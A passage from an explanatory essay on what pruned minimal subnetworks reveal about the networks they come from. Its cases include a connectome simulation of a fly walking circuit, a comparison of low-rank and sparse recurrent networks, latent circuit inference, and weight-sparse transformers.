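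Pugliese and colleagues did a similar calculation with the measured weights of all the circuit's connections and also got about 14 cycles per second. They first reduced every gain by a quarter to account for the neurons' responses leveling off. With the reduced gains, the eigenvalues for one time step are slightly below 1 in magnitude, so the oscillation slowly fades, whereas at full gain it would grow. Their simulations are therefore better evidence of a lasting rhythm, because the circuit kept oscillating both in the original model and in one whose neurons fire separate spikes.

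Walking flies take about 7 to 15 steps per second, so the model's rhythm is about right. But its frequency depends heavily on the time constant, τ. According to the formula, the loop would run at 28 cycles per second with τ at 10 milliseconds and at about 8 with τ at 35 milliseconds. The full model's frequency changed with the time constant in the same way. The match with real flies therefore tests the chosen time constant at least as much as the wiring.

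The mechanism also differs from the half-centre, the traditional model of a pattern generator, in which two groups of neurons take turns inhibiting each other. Rune Berg, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, called the lack of mutual inhibition "a bit surprising" in The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026).

### Which neurons does the full model need?

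Pugliese and colleagues then silenced the circuit's neurons one at a time in the full network. Silencing either E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm. Silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over. In the model of the female fly, I2 and E3 were dispensable in the same way. E1 and E2 therefore resemble unit S in the storage network, which has no backup, while I1 resembles unit A, which has one.

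An earlier conference abstract, *Connectome simulations reveal a putative central pattern generator microcircuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, 2025), had called all three neurons "necessary and sufficient". The version published in *Nature* in October 2026, *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2026), uses the phrase again and extends the result to four wiring maps and all six legs. But I1 itself is not necessary according to the 2025 silencing tests, though some strong inhibitory neuron may be.

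### What the small circuit lost

A stronger input to DNg100 made the motor neurons oscillate faster in the full network but did not change the oscillation frequency in the three-neuron circuit.

A likely reason is that the small circuit behaves almost linearly. If neurons respond in proportion to their input whenever it is above zero, doubling the drive to a circuit doubles every neuron's activity and leaves the timing unchanged. The model neurons also have thresholds and maximum rates, but Pugliese and colleagues report that most of the rhythmic activity stayed in the nearly linear range. In the full network, a stronger command could push more neurons above their thresholds and so change the circuit that produces the rhythm. Nobody has yet worked out which neurons those might be. Pugliese and colleagues suggest extending the screen to look for larger circuits that retain frequency control.

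The screen did not select for those neurons, because its score measures only how regular the motor neurons' activity is. A network can pass at any frequency and with only one active motor neuron. Pugliese and colleagues call their criterion "quite permissive".

Other parts of walking were missing even before pruning. DNg100 typically activated only two to five motor neurons in the male model, and some muscles that a walking fly probably uses, such as the main ones that bend the leg at the tibia, were silent or had no rhythm. The muscles that swing the leg forward and back alternated consistently, but the left and right legs kept no fixed timing relative to each other, even when both copies of DNg100 were active.

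### Experiments on living flies

The experiments used optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then switch them on with a laser. Pugliese and colleagues activated DNg100 this way in seven headless flies, which walked on a ball floating on air. Brighter light made the flies walk faster and step more often. Stepping frequency was significantly higher at the medium and high intensities than at the low one, but did not differ significantly between medium and high.

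The experimental result matched the full model's prediction but not the three-neuron circuit's. It is good evidence for the full model and shows that E1, E2 and I1 cannot be the complete mechanism for walking.

A second experiment tested the search through the descending neurons. Four cells of a type called DNb08 had scored highly, although nobody had studied what they do. When Pugliese and colleagues activated them in ten headless flies, the front and middle legs moved rhythmically. The movements looked like the searching motions that insects make when their feet are off the ground, rather than walking, and they were more reliable when the researchers removed the ball.

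Pruning the model with DNb08 active produced a five-neuron circuit in 45.4% of screens. It again contained E1 and E2, along with the excitatory neurons E4 and E5 and one inhibitory neuron, I2. Pugliese and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that different leg movements share a core rhythm generator.

Silencing E1 in the full network badly disrupted the DNb08 rhythm, yet 129 of the 1,024 DNb08 screens ended in a working circuit without E1, consisting of E2, E3, E4, E5 and I1. Perhaps E1 was dispensable only with the cell properties drawn for those screens. Or E1 may be like component v2 in the exclusive-or example, needed only because of what the rest of the network does. Silencing E1 in the full network with the same 129 sets of cell properties would show which explanation is right.

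Neither experiment touched the three neurons of the proposed walking circuit:

| Prediction | Where it comes from | Result in living flies |
|---|---|---|
| Activating DNb08 moves the legs rhythmically | Full model | Confirmed |
| Activating DNg100 more strongly speeds up stepping | Full model, but not the three-neuron circuit | Confirmed |
| Silencing E1 or E2 stops the rhythm that DNg100 drives | Full model and pruning screens | Untested |
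| Silencing I1 alone does not stop it | Full model | Untested |
| The circuit needs no neurons that burst by themselves | Three-neuron circuit | Untested |

Silencing E1 or E2 requires flies bred to let researchers target those cells specifically, and as of early November 2026 nobody had silenced any of the three neurons in a living fly. Testing the last prediction requires electrical recordings from the cells. If E1 turned out to burst by itself, the loop might still help shape the rhythm without being its source.

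Until someone does these experiments, realistic output from the model is limited evidence that its mechanism is right. *The digital sphinx* (2026), by Brunton and Tuthill, who led the fly study, and two colleagues, gives an extreme example. They connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, although the wiring came from an animal without legs. The nerve-cord model has no trained part that could compensate for wrong wiring, but a regular rhythm in a few motor neurons is also much easier to produce than realistic walking.

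### A second circuit, found by tracing connections

Sapkal, Bidaye and colleagues (2026), an independent group, started with behaviour and reached a different circuit. In *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, they studied how much of the walking rhythm comes from the nerve cord and how much from the legs. They activated DNg100 and two other types of descending neuron, DNg97 and MDN, in headless flies. Some flies walked on a normal surface and some on a slippery one, which kept the legs from coordinating through the ground. Others hung in the air or had lost the outer half of each leg. The flies made walking movements in every condition, and those with shortened legs moved the remaining parts.

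Sapkal and colleagues concluded that each leg has its own pattern generator, with a natural period that appears when the leg sends less feedback. Pathways within the nervous system coordinate the legs, and signals from the legs and the brain adjust that coordination. Activating several types of descending neuron together made the flies walk faster, so a living fly's speed may depend on which of these neurons are active as well as how strongly each one is active.

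They then used these results to narrow a search of the wiring map. As The Transmitter reports, they traced the connections of descending neurons that make headless flies walk forwards, walk backwards or stop, and found that these converge on five neurons. The same five-neuron pattern occurs in every leg's part of the cord. The circuit connects directly to the leg's motor neurons and to neurons that cross the cord and inhibit the matching circuit on the other side. This inhibition could explain how the left and right legs alternate, which Pugliese and colleagues' model did not reproduce.

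The traced five-neuron circuit shares one neuron with the circuit of E1, E2 and I1, and two with the DNb08 circuit. Bidaye called the overlap "really encouraging". But because the traced circuit has only one of E1, E2 and I1, it lacks E1, E2 or both, and the simulated rhythm stopped when either was missing.

Neither group knows exactly why the circuits differ, but both point to their methods. Bidaye notes that the simulation didn't coordinate the left and right sides and produced strong rhythms in only some motor neurons, so its circuit can't be "the whole story". Brunton and Tuthill are now looking for the neurons that coordinate the two sides. Ronald Calabrese, a biologist who worked on neither study, thinks the tracing could have missed neurons too, because it followed only direct connections from the descending neurons.

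The synapse counts support Calabrese's point. DNg100 makes 187 synapses onto E1 but none onto E2 or I1. DNg97 makes 32 onto E1, and Pugliese and colleagues list no connection of ten or more synapses from it to E2 or I1. A search that starts from these two command neurons and stops after one step could therefore find E1, but it would miss E2, which E1 excites most strongly within the circuit, and I1, which inhibits E1.

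The two searches also used different criteria. Pugliese and colleagues kept the neurons needed to produce a simulated rhythm, whereas Sapkal and colleagues looked for neurons that receive several walking commands. A neuron could receive every command and still not generate the rhythm, for instance if it only passes the rhythm to the muscles. Simulating the five traced neurons alone, with a constant input, would show whether they can oscillate.

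## What a minimal network shows about the original

Pruning the fly model showed that three simulated neurons can produce a walking rhythm by themselves. To learn which of the three the full model needed, Pugliese and colleagues had to go back and silence them there. Researchers draw several kinds of conclusion from pruned networks, and each one needs its own evidence. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

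| Claim | Test it needs | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| These parts can do the task | Run them alone | The test misses some of the network's abilities |
| The original network uses them | Disturb them inside the full network, with the original weights | They are a backup that normally has no effect |
| The original network needs them | Silence them in the full network | Other parts take over |
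| This is the algorithm | Predict the effects of new inputs and of changes to units | Different algorithms predict the same results |
| Other networks trained on the task work the same way | Train and prune many networks | Another training run finds a different mechanism |

### Abilities that the pruning test misses

If a pruned network passes its test, the remaining parts can do what the test measures. Pruning can still damage the network's other abilities without lowering its score.

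Between childhood and adulthood, people lose an estimated 40–60% of the excitatory synapses in the prefrontal cortex. Working memory and self-control improve during adolescence, yet children are better at some kinds of learning, including languages. *Synaptic pruning, myelination and the emergence of psychiatric disorders in late adolescence* (Averbeck and Brunel, 2026) simulates this pruning in recurrent networks that store each memory as a sequence of activity patterns.

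Their simplest network had 20,000 units with about 200 incoming connections each. The weights came from a formula for learning:

w_ij = (1/K) Σ_s J_s Σ_μ ξ_i(s, μ+1) ξ_j(s, μ)

Here ξ_j(s, μ) is the activity of unit j in pattern μ of sequence s, and K is the number of connections a unit receives. The formula strengthens the connection from j to i if j is active in one pattern and i is active in the next, so each pattern triggers the one after it. J_s sets the strength of the whole sequence, and Averbeck and Brunel made it larger for emotionally intense events.

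Averbeck and Brunel stored three sequences of different strengths. Before pruning, the network could replay all three if it started from the exact first pattern. They then removed the weakest connections and strengthened the others to keep the total strength the same. The strong memories came to dominate the network's activity, and the weak ones contributed less. A test that covered only the strong memories would miss the harm to the weak ones and might even show an improvement.

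A second simulation, without pruning, shows that a network can also hold information that doesn't show in its current behaviour. The network learned to link a cue to an unpleasant outcome, then learned that the same cue was safe. It stopped replaying the unpleasant sequence, but the connections behind it had only partly decayed, and the network relearned the link quickly. If we had pruned it while it was treating the cue as safe, we could have removed what was left of those connections without changing its responses.

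*Structural synaptogenesis superior to functional modulation in a pruning-based recurrent network model* (2026) gives a more direct example of lost flexibility. To model obsessive-compulsive disorder, the researchers pruned 60% of a network's connections, mainly weak ones that had recently mattered little to the training task. They chose 60% because it impaired the network's ability to switch between rules without leaving the network nearly disconnected. The result therefore shows that pruning can make a network less flexible, but not how often it does.

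Pruning may impair new learning because it normally fixes a weight at zero permanently, so later training can't use that connection. For example, pruning the storage network to S and A removes a chain that a later task with a longer delay might need. We could check for such losses by giving the full and pruned networks the same training on a new task and comparing how quickly they learn.

### Does the original network use the same parts?

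The parts that remain after pruning came from the original network, which suggests that the original also uses them to do the task. Retraining or rescaling the pruned network undermines this inference, because the original has the same connections but not the weights that now make them work. If the pruned network still does the task with the original weights restored, this objection no longer applies.

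The original may work differently from the minimal network even when pruning leaves every remaining weight unchanged. For example, the storage network still passes its test when we prune it to {S, C, D}. But in the full network, A switches S off one step before D's inhibition can do so. The chain through C and D is a working mechanism that the original contains but normally doesn't use.

We can check whether the parts we removed had been affecting the remaining units by running the original and pruned networks on the same inputs and comparing the activity of the units they share. Unit S switches off a step later in the pruned network, which shows that something we removed had been affecting it. But units C and D behave identically in both networks, so matching activity is not evidence that the original uses a unit.

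In a chaotic network, we have to compare attractors instead, as Hemmer and colleagues do with their geometric score. For a network with several stable states, we can start the full and pruned versions from many random states and count how often each version reaches each attractor. These counts could show that most starting states now lead to one memory, even if the pruned network still passes its original test.

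Another approach is to change a unit's activity inside the full network. In an interchange intervention, we copy a unit's activity from one run into another and check whether the output changes as our explanation predicts. Copying S's activity from a run where the bit is on into a run where it is off turns the bit on, as we would expect if S stores the bit.

However, these interventions can mislead us. If we copy D's activity from just after an off pulse into a run in which the bit is on, S switches off. This makes D look important, although its inhibition normally arrives too late to matter. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent dispute over the same problem, in which critics warned that interventions may activate dormant pathways.

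We can avoid the problem by removing a unit from the full network and checking the activity as well as whether the network passes. The storage network still passes when we remove either A or D. Removing A makes S switch off a step later, but removing D doesn't change the timing of S, so the network uses A but not D.

### Backups and necessity

Every part of a minimal subnetwork is indispensable within that subnetwork, but the original network may not need it, because other parts may do the same job. Suppose a task involves five separate jobs, and the original network has three interchangeable parts for each. A minimal subnetwork keeps one part per job, so there are 3⁵ = 243 of them, all the same size. Removing any part from one of these subnetworks makes it fail, but the original can lose any one of its fifteen parts and still work, because two others can do the same job.

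The direct test is to silence each part in the full network, as Pugliese and colleagues did when they found that the fly model still worked without I1. Repeated pruning in different random orders helps identify the backups. In the example, each of the fifteen parts would appear in about a third of the resulting circuits, while a part with no backup would appear in all of them. Counting how often each part appears is more informative here than checking whether two searches produce the same circuit, since they would do so only once in 243 times.

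A part that belongs to every minimal subnetwork must be necessary. If the network could perform the task without it, we could prune the rest down to a minimal subnetwork that didn't include it. A limited number of searches can't show that a part belongs to every minimal subnetwork, because the next search might find one without it. But silencing the part in the full network shows in one test whether it is necessary.

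We can also silence a whole circuit and run the rest of the network. If the rest still performs the task, it contains a second complete mechanism. If it fails, the circuit contains something the rest can't replace, though that may be only a single unit. Csordás and colleagues did a version of this when they removed one of the two adders in their LSTM and the other still worked.

A part can also be necessary without doing any of the computation we want to explain. In the exclusive-or example from Hadad and colleagues, v2 is necessary only because it cancels v3. In a recurrent network, silencing one unit could push others far outside their usual range of activity. Holding the unit at its average activity instead, or silencing it only briefly, can help separate these side effects from the loss of the unit's own contribution.

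### Many algorithms for one network

Knowing which parts a network uses, and their weights, may not be enough to identify a single algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found that thousands of explanations can fit even a very small network. They trained a feedforward network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute exclusive-or. The network is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed exclusive-or perfectly by themselves.

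The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, but the same activity can fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both its inputs are off, 1 when only one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Méloux and colleagues kept every interpretation that was consistent from layer to layer, which left an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

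Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Many algorithms compute exclusive-or. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, while another checks for the first input without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match their steps to the network's neurons, with at least one match for each candidate. All 159 matches passed every interchange intervention.

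As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. Every network had more than one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

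These counts probably exaggerate how uncertain we should be about a pruned network. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, including any with unnecessary parts. The storage network has five circuits by that count, but only two are minimal. Exclusive-or also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few ways to tell algorithms apart. A recurrent network has to give the right output over long sequences, which should rule out more candidates. But Méloux and colleagues didn't test recurrent networks, and they report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

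Whether this matters depends on what we want from the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make identical predictions. If two algorithms predict the same response to every input and intervention we care about, either may be good enough for predicting or controlling the network. If their predictions differ, we can run an experiment to distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any component out.

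A convincing account of a pruned network's weights is easier to defend as one algorithm the network implements than as the only one. The bonsai cycle is a favourable case because its two units take only four combinations of values, and the rule covers them all.

### Do other training runs find the same mechanism?

Even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to the next. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak showed this in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), using networks of only two units. Each network started with the first unit at 1 and the second at 0, and had to swap these values after a fixed time. They trained 10,000 networks from random starting weights and found several solutions. In one, the activity settled near the target. In another, it kept circling past the target, and in a third it passed through the target once and then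 faded to zero. All of these networks have the same graph, so these solutions cannot be distinguished by topology.

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third after a gap equal to the one between the first two. The gaps in training lasted 20 to 50 steps. Some networks timed both gaps by following the same path through their hidden states, while others used a separate path for each.

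The difference became obvious when the researchers tested gaps outside the training range. If the second pulse came too late, a network that used the same path for both gaps could produce its output before the pulse arrived. In a task that required comparing two pulses, some networks stored the first pulse as a nearly constant state and others as a repeating cycle. Both kinds did well on the training inputs, but the output of one cycling network began to oscillate when the pulses were stronger and the delays longer.

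The variety of solutions was limited. Turner and colleagues summarised each network's behaviour as a small graph of states and the inputs that move the network between them. On the task with matching gaps, four such graphs described 93% of the 400 networks. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) likewise found four mechanisms among thousands of networks trained on one memory task. On another task, Turner and colleagues found that the networks differed only in degree, and they suspect that a task allows less varied solutions if it requires an informative output at every moment rather than once at the end.

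The type of network matters too. On the task with matching gaps, the most common solution among GRUs (recurrent networks with gates) didn't appear in any of the 400 ordinary networks.

A later study measured this variety, known as solution degeneracy, across 3,400 recurrent networks. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained groups of 50 networks until they reached similar errors, then compared them in three ways:

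- **Dynamics.** For each network, they fitted a matrix that predicts the next state of its activity from recent ones. The distance between two networks is the difference between their matrices after the best possible rotation or reflection. To see how much difference to expect by chance, they also compared samples of activity from the same network.
- **Weights.** They renumbered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference between the two weight matrices.
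- **Behaviour.** They doubled the length of the trials or of the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

One of the four tasks is a larger version of the storage task, in which the network has to remember the latest pulse on each of several channels. The others were comparing two pulses, generating a sine wave and keeping track of a moving position. Huang and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the tasks and several features of the networks:

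| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| More feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on its initial random patterns. Larger networks usually do less of it, so Huang and colleagues held it constant when they changed network size. In a summary with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) emphasise that networks with more similar dynamics don't necessarily behave more alike on unfamiliar inputs.

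The most important result for pruning is that networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. If we find a loop that stores a value in one trained network, another may store it in a similar way with quite different wiring. We should therefore be more cautious about generalising a pruned network's graph than its attractors.

However, part of the difference in weights may come from how Huang and colleagues measured it. In their networks, reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, except its connection to itself, reverses the sign of its activity without affecting the output. Renumbering the units doesn't correct for this, so two equivalent networks can appear far apart, and more so if their weights are larger. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, which could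 increase the distance even between equivalent solutions. Their measure of dynamics allows for reflections, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Structures that recur

Different networks sometimes end up with the same structure after pruning. This is better evidence about the task than any single pruned graph, whose structure could be accidental. *Pruning deep neural networks generates a sparse, bio-inspired nonlinear controller* (2022) describes 858 feedforward networks that controlled a simulated insect's flight and had lost 93% of their connections. In every network, pruning had cut all the connections from the same input, the starting angular velocity of the head and thorax. That input may be redundant because the motion of the head and thorax is coupled to that of the abdomen.

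Comparing networks can also show which parts of a mechanism are stable and which vary. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several internal structures, but in most runs the units that produced the theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the others. Similarly, in the fly model, E1 and E2 appeared in every common walking circuit, while the inhibitory neuron varied.

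Agreement between searches is less convincing if they all share the same bias. The hubs in Hemmer and colleagues' networks, for example, may reflect a score based only on the readout units. The sparsity penalty in Huang and colleagues' experiments also made networks more alike, so some of the similarity between sparse networks may come from the penalty.

Training can add its own bias. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to search for solutions that ordinary training misses. The method trains networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear formula can predict its activity from that of the earlier networks. On standard neuroscience tasks, the new networks held information in activity that kept changing instead of relying on fixed points. Some did better under difficult conditions that were absent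 from training. So even if a hundred ordinary training runs all produce fixed points, the task may not require them.

A sufficient circuit gives researchers a precise hypothesis to test, even before they know whether the original network uses or needs it. The fly model has 4,604 neurons, which form about 10.6 million pairs, far too many to test by silencing each pair in living flies. Pruning narrowed the search to a few neurons and predicted the effect of silencing each one.

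## When the computation is spread across many connections

The fly model's walking rhythm depended on two particular neurons, E1 and E2, which pruning could find. A trained network may have no such neurons. Each weight might instead add a little to a pattern of activity shared by all the units, so that no small set of connections is the mechanism. Pruning would still return a small graph that someone could explain, but another search might return a completely different one. This is the most serious objection to the method. A network simple enough to solve by hand shows how pruning can give such different answers.

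### One memory made of 10,000 weights

Take a network of 100 units with the weights

W = m nᵀ / N, where N = 100

Here m and n are lists of 100 numbers, and the weight from unit j to unit i is m_i n_j / 100. Every column of W is a multiple of m, so W has rank one. A low-rank network is one whose weight matrix is the sum of a few products like this.

Without inputs or biases, unit i receives m_i κ, where

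κ = (Σ n_j h_j) / 100

The units therefore influence one another only through κ, a weighted average of their activities. Suppose that each m_i is 1 or −1 at random, that n_i = 1.2 m_i, and that f is the tanh function. Unit i's next activity is then m_i tanh(κ), and putting these activities back into the average gives

κ(t+1) = λ tanh(κ(t)), where λ = (Σ n_i m_i) / 100 = 1.2

A network of 100 tanh units joined by 10,000 weights, each of size 0.012, can store one bit. When all its units are equally active, each follows the same rule as a single tanh unit with a self-connection of 1.2, which has two stable active states because its weight is above 1. Each of the network's weights supplies only one ten-thousandth of the total feedback, λ = 1.2, so removing any one of them has little effect. Magnitude pruning can't rank them because they are all the same size.

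Suppose we now delete 90% of the weights at random and multiply the rest by 10, much as noise-prune strengthens the connections it keeps. This leaves 1,000 weights, give or take 30, each of size 0.12. The feedback is about 0.12 × 1,000 / 100 = 1.2, usually to within a few percent, so the network still stores its bit.

A second random draw also keeps about 1,000 weights, and the resulting network works just as well. But only about 100 of the original 10,000 weights are kept in both draws, so the two graphs share about 10% of their connections. Any hub or loop we found in one graph would mostly be a result of the random draw.

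Leaving the remaining connections at their original strength doesn't help. The feedback falls below 1 once a sixth of the weights are removed, so greedy deletion in a random order would stop with about 8,300 connections. That subnetwork would be minimal, even though none of its connections was special in the original network.

If we prune a network repeatedly in different random orders and the surviving connections overlap no more than they would by chance, the computation may be spread across many connections, or the network may contain backup circuits. We can tell which by checking whether the surviving connections work with their original weights. A small circuit chosen from among backups does, but a small part of the rank-one network works only after we strengthen its connections.

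### When the approximation fails

Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out how many random deletions such a network can survive. A full rank-one matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which is the feedback λ. Random deletion shrinks it and also creates many small eigenvalues, which fill a disc around zero. If s is the fraction of weights removed, then

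main eigenvalue = (1 − s) σ_mn

radius of the disc = σ² √(s(1 − s)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the numbers in m and in n, and σ_mn is their covariance. In our example the two variances differ, so we replace σ² with the product of the two standard deviations, which is 1.2. With 90% of the weights gone, the main eigenvalue is 0.12 and the radius is 0.036. Multiplying the survivors by 10 raises these to 1.2 and 0.36, so the intended feedback is still more than three times as strong as the accidental feedback.

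The approximation fails when the disc reaches the main eigenvalue. In our network m and n are perfectly correlated, so this happens only when each unit has about one incoming connection left. If their correlation were 0.2, the formulas predict that the approximation would fail at 80% removal, with 20 connections left per unit. A network of 10,000 units with the same correlation could lose 99.75% of its weights, leaving 25 per unit. The number of connections each unit keeps therefore matters more than the percentage removed.

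If both the main eigenvalue and the disc's radius are below 1, activity dies away. If the main eigenvalue is above 1 and larger than the radius, the network has stable states along the pattern m. If the radius is above 1 and larger than the main eigenvalue, activity becomes chaotic.

The approximation can also fail if a few units supply most of the sum Σ n_i m_i, since random deletion might remove the few weights that carry the feedback. But in that case the network has a small circuit for pruning to find, so the objection no longer applies.

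Herbert and Ostojic also built a sparse rank-one network to give a positive output only if the average strength of a fluctuating input signal was above a threshold. Each of its 2,000 units had 200 incoming connections, so 90% of the possible connections were missing. The network started in the lower of two stable states, and a strong enough signal pushed it into the upper one.

The network did this accurately, with a main eigenvalue of 8 and a disc of radius 1.3, so it was far from the point of failure. When Herbert and Ostojic removed more connections without compensating, signals that were too weak began to trigger a positive output. Increasing the overlap between m and n to restore the main eigenvalue fixed this. They designed the network by hand, so it shows that a low-rank computation can survive random pruning but doesn't show that trained networks compute this way.

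Whether strengthening the surviving connections helps may depend on the network's rank. In a conference abstract, *Unraveling the effects of different pruning rules on network dynamics*, Tripathi, Wang and Choi (2025) report that strengthening preserves the dynamics of low-rank networks but does worse than plain pruning when the rank is high. They attribute this to stronger high-dimensional activity, which pruning introduces. The formulas above may explain the difference, since strengthening enlarges the disc and the main eigenvalue by the same factor. This does no harm if the main eigenvalue is far outside the disc, but a high-rank network may have many useful eigenvalues close to the disc.

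Strengthening helped a great deal in Senthil and Chaudhuri's task-trained networks. We would expect this if those networks relied on a few shared patterns of activity, but it is only indirect evidence that they did.

### Fitting a small circuit to the shared patterns

If the mechanism lies in shared patterns, we could look for those patterns directly. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fit a small recurrent network, the latent circuit, to the activity of a large one. Their method models the large network's activity y as

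y = Q x

where x holds the activities of the circuit's few nodes. Each column of Q is a pattern of activity across all the units of the large network, and the patterns are at right angles to one another. The nodes follow their own recurrent rule:

dx/dt = −x + f(w x + v u)

Here u is the task input, v holds the input weights, w holds the connections between nodes, and f is ReLU. The method adjusts Q and all the weights until the circuit reproduces both the large network's activity and the correct answers to the task. If the fit is good, the large network's weights should also contain the circuit's connections, because the mathematics implies w = Qᵀ W Q.

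For the rank-one network, we can take a single node whose pattern is m/10, which has length 1. The formula then gives w = mᵀ W m / 100 = 1.2, which is the feedback λ. Each of the two randomly pruned and strengthened versions also gives about 1.2. These two versions share only 10% of their connections, but their latent circuits are almost the same.

Langdon and Engel tested the method on networks of 50 units that made context-dependent decisions. On each trial, the network received a stimulus with a direction of motion (left or right) and a colour (red or green). An earlier cue indicated which feature to use. Left motion and green each meant "choose left", and right motion and red each meant "choose right", so the network had to ignore the uncued feature when the two disagreed.

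They gave the latent circuit eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. It accounted for 96% of the variance in the activity of the large network they examined most closely. In the circuit, the motion and colour nodes excited the matching choice nodes, while each context node inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. In the motion context, for example, the context node suppressed the colour nodes, so they had little influence on the choice.

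Langdon and Engel checked the large network's weights, because a good fit doesn't prove that the network works like the circuit. The matrix Qᵀ W Q closely matched the circuit's connections, with a correlation of 0.89, although the fitting had used only activity. They then changed the large network's weights to see whether its behaviour changed as the circuit predicted. Changing the circuit's connection from node j to node i corresponds to adding a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are the two nodes' patterns. This rank-one change can alter all 2,500 weights slightly.

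The circuit correctly predicted the results of two tests on the large network. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes caused colour to influence the large network's choices when only motion should have. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node made the network choose right less often in the colour context.

Langdon and Engel also showed that a network can carry information it doesn't use. They trained a linear decoder to read the direction of motion from the large network's activity, and it detected a strong signal even in the colour context. But pushing the activity along the decoder's direction hardly changed the network's choices, while an equal push along the latent circuit's motion direction changed them as expected.

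They repeated the fitting on 200 networks trained from different random weights. For a single network, the best fits nearly always agreed, with an average correlation of 0.98 between their connections. The latent circuits for different networks varied more and fell into three groups, but all three groups used the same kind of suppression, even though the networks' full weight matrices differed.

| | Pruned network | Latent circuit |
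|---|---|---|
| A node is | One original unit | A pattern across all the units |
| A connection is | One original weight, sometimes rescaled | A pattern across the whole weight matrix |
| What determines its size | The performance standard and the search | The number of nodes the researchers choose |
| Direct test | Silence a unit or cut a connection | Change many weights together |
| One way it can mislead | Another search keeps different parts | A circuit fits the activity but is not the mechanism |

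A pruned network is more useful than a latent circuit in the fly, because researchers can look for E1 and try to silence it. Nobody could easily test a latent circuit by changing thousands of synapses by tiny, precise amounts. Langdon and Engel fit latent circuits to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys and found similar suppression, but they couldn't test it by altering connections. The circuits' patterns accounted for only 11% and 7% of the total variance in the recordings.

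Langdon and Engel conclude that in large networks, unlike small circuits, "individual connections do not carry specific functions". Their results fit this view, but they did not try to prune the 50-unit networks. A small circuit of a few strongly connected units could also produce a low-dimensional pattern of activity. Pruning the same networks repeatedly, without strengthening the remaining connections, would show whether the suppression depends on a few connections or on many.

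### Training a network to use few connections

The main reply to the objection is to train the network differently. One unit with a self-connection of 1.2 stores a bit as well as the 10,000 weights do, but ordinary training does little to favor that solution. Training that limits the number of connections favors it, and produced the readable bonsai networks described earlier. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried this kind of training on language models.

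In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use operations called attention heads to look back at earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of carrying a hidden state forward.

After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and usually reduced the number they kept gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A weight at zero could return if a later step made it large enough, so the network could keep changing which connections it used. They also allowed only about one in four units to be active at once.

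To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Like Csordás and colleagues, they learned a mask for each task by gradient descent, but they applied it to the model's nodes. These nodes are its neurons and the individual channels that carry information between its layers. They held each removed node at its average activity and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set error on the task.

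Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this gap may arise because Gao and colleagues measured size by counting the nonzero weights between the nodes they kept, and a dense model has far more of these for the same number of nodes. A later replication counted nodes instead and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap.

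Their clearest circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

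Removing the circuits from the full models badly damaged performance on their tasks.

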